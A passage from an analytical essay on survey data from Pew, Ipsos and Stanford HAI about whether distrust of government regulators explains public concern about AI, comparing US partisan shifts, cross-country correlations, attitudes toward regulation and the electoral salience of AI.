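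It did. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose 10 points among Democrats and fell 6 among Republicans. Comparing the two parties gives

effect = (10 + 6) / (20 + 9) = 0.55

which means that each additional point of distrust went with about half a point of additional concern. On that estimate, the five-point national rise in distrust would have added about three points of concern. To bring concern down from the 52% that Pew Research Center found in June 2026 to its 2021 level of 37%, distrust of the government would have to fall by about 27 points.

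The estimate is probably too high because it assumes that the election affected concern only by changing people's confidence in the regulator. A Democrat might also become more concerned about AI because Trump promotes it, and the calculation counts that as an effect of distrust. The estimate is also for concern, and distrust might have less effect on answers to Pew's forecast question.

The cause could also run the other way. Someone who already thinks AI will be a disaster could conclude that a government that still allows it isn't regulating it effectively. In 19 of the countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece the difference was 35 points. This shows that the two attitudes go together in the same people, which national averages alone can't show, but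 it doesn't show which came first. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* explains that Pew couldn't make the comparison for the United States because it had asked the two questions there in separate surveys.

### Comparing countries

Countries where people trust their government on AI also tend to be the ones where people like AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from the university's institute for human-centred AI, highlights Ipsos's finding that the United States had the lowest trust of any country surveyed, while Southeast Asian countries had the highest. The table shows some of the countries that both Ipsos and Pew covered in spring 2025:

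| Country | Trust government to regulate AI (Ipsos) | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos) | Trust country to regulate AI (Pew) | More concerned than excited (Pew) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia | 76% | 85% | 74% | 32% |
| India | 65% | 67% | 89% | 19% |
| Argentina | 61% | 57% | 33% | 39% |
| Italy | 50% | 53% | 37% | 50% |
| Germany | 49% | 49% | 70% | 29% |
| South Korea | 46% | 67% | 55% | 16% |
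| Australia | 46% | 47% | 65% | 49% |
| Canada | 40% | 40% | 64% | 45% |
| Japan | 32% | 48% | 41% | 28% |
| United States | 31% | 42% | 44% | 50% |

Across the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed, trust in the government correlates strongly (0.78) with seeing more benefits than drawbacks in AI, and the United States is close to the overall pattern. Taken at face value, where trust is ten percentage points higher, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks is about seven points higher.

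The correlation between trust in regulators and seeing benefits in AI should be read cautiously, because much of it comes from differences between regions, and Southeast Asia differs from Europe in far more than its trust in regulators. Among the 15 countries in Europe and North America (without Mexico) plus Australia, the correlation drops to about 0.5, and ten more points of trust go with fewer than three more points on benefits. With so few countries, a correlation of that size is barely distinguishable from chance. Ipsos favours another explanation, that the countries most excited about AI are the ones that most expect it to help their economy.

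A second problem is that some populations are more trusting, or agree more readily with survey statements in general. Ipsos's question about trusting people not to discriminate is a good check because it isn't about AI. Its correlation with seeing more benefits than drawbacks is 0.76, almost the same as the 0.78 for trust in the government, so the 0.78 isn't good evidence that AI regulation in particular makes the difference. But a habit of agreeing can't be the whole explanation, since Americans were far more likely than Indonesians to agree that AI makes them nervous.

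Using two surveys instead of one removes most of this shared answering style. Ipsos and Pew have 21 countries in common:

| Trust measured by | Outlook measured by | Countries | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ipsos | Ipsos, more benefits than drawbacks | 21 | 0.75 |
| Pew | Ipsos, more benefits than drawbacks | 21 | 0.26 |
| Pew | Pew, more concerned than excited | 25 | −0.51 |

The correlation between trust and views on benefits is too weak to distinguish from zero when the trust figures come from Pew and the views on benefits from Ipsos. The two firms' trust figures have a correlation of only about 0.3 across countries, although the firms asked similar questions in the same months. Argentina is one of the more trusting countries in Ipsos's data and the second least trusting in Pew's, and Canada is nearly the reverse. Ipsos interviewed people under 75 who were online, while Pew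 interviewed most people by phone or in person, which must matter a good deal in countries where many people are offline. The claim that Americans trust their government least also depends on the survey. In Pew's data, Greece, Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Japan all had less trust than the United States.

Individual countries still disprove a strong version of the argument, that low trust always leads to low expectations. People in Japan had little trust but also little concern, and Canadians and Australians were nearly as concerned as Americans even though about two-thirds of them trusted their country to regulate AI when Pew asked. Trust may well have some effect on what people expect of AI, as the changes within the two American parties suggest. But nothing in the country data supports the idea that Americans would become optimists if they had a regulator they trusted.

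Pew's international results show that people judge an AI regulator by their general opinion of it. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 37% the United States and 27% China. Europeans who support right-wing populist parties trusted the United States more than other Europeans did, and the EU less. In Indonesia and South Africa, where China is more popular than the United States, more people trusted China on AI. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own country (44%).

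### What people want from regulation

The parties have swapped places on the regulator, but they hardly differ on regulation. In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project, which runs surveys in all 50 US states, asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Stanford HAI's report gives the results:

| Group | Not far enough | Too far | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
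| All adults | 41% | 27% | 33% |
| Democrats | 45% | 27% | 28% |
| Republicans | 40% | 28% | 33% |
| Ages 18–29 | 38% | 35% | 27% |
| Ages 65 and over | 51% | 16% | 33% |

In every state, more people expected AI regulation to not go far enough than to go too far. Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic age group about AI, but surprisingly, they are almost evenly split on whether regulation will do too little or too much. Perhaps many of them are thinking of rules about the chatbots they use. The question asked what people expect regulation to do, so it's only an indirect guide to what they want.

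Supporters of regulation can quote the 41% and the 27%, but opponents can quote an equally accurate figure in the same report, from a survey by Ipsos and Google, which has an obvious stake in the answer. In that survey, 53% of Americans said advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI mattered more, while 44% chose protecting industries that AI may affect through regulation. Respondents had to choose between regulation and progress in fields including medicine, where Americans have their highest hopes for AI, and the wording presented regulation as a way to protect industries. Someone who wants strict safety tests for AI but doesn't care what happens to film studios would pick the first answer.

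### Opinion and votes

Pew's question doesn't measure salience, which is how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues. A person can sincerely answer "very negative" and still vote based on the price of groceries. If, for example, one in twenty of the 40% who expect a negative impact would change their vote over AI, that would be 2% of adults, enough to decide a close race but not to change the result of most elections. The share could be much higher in a county where a company wants to build a data center.
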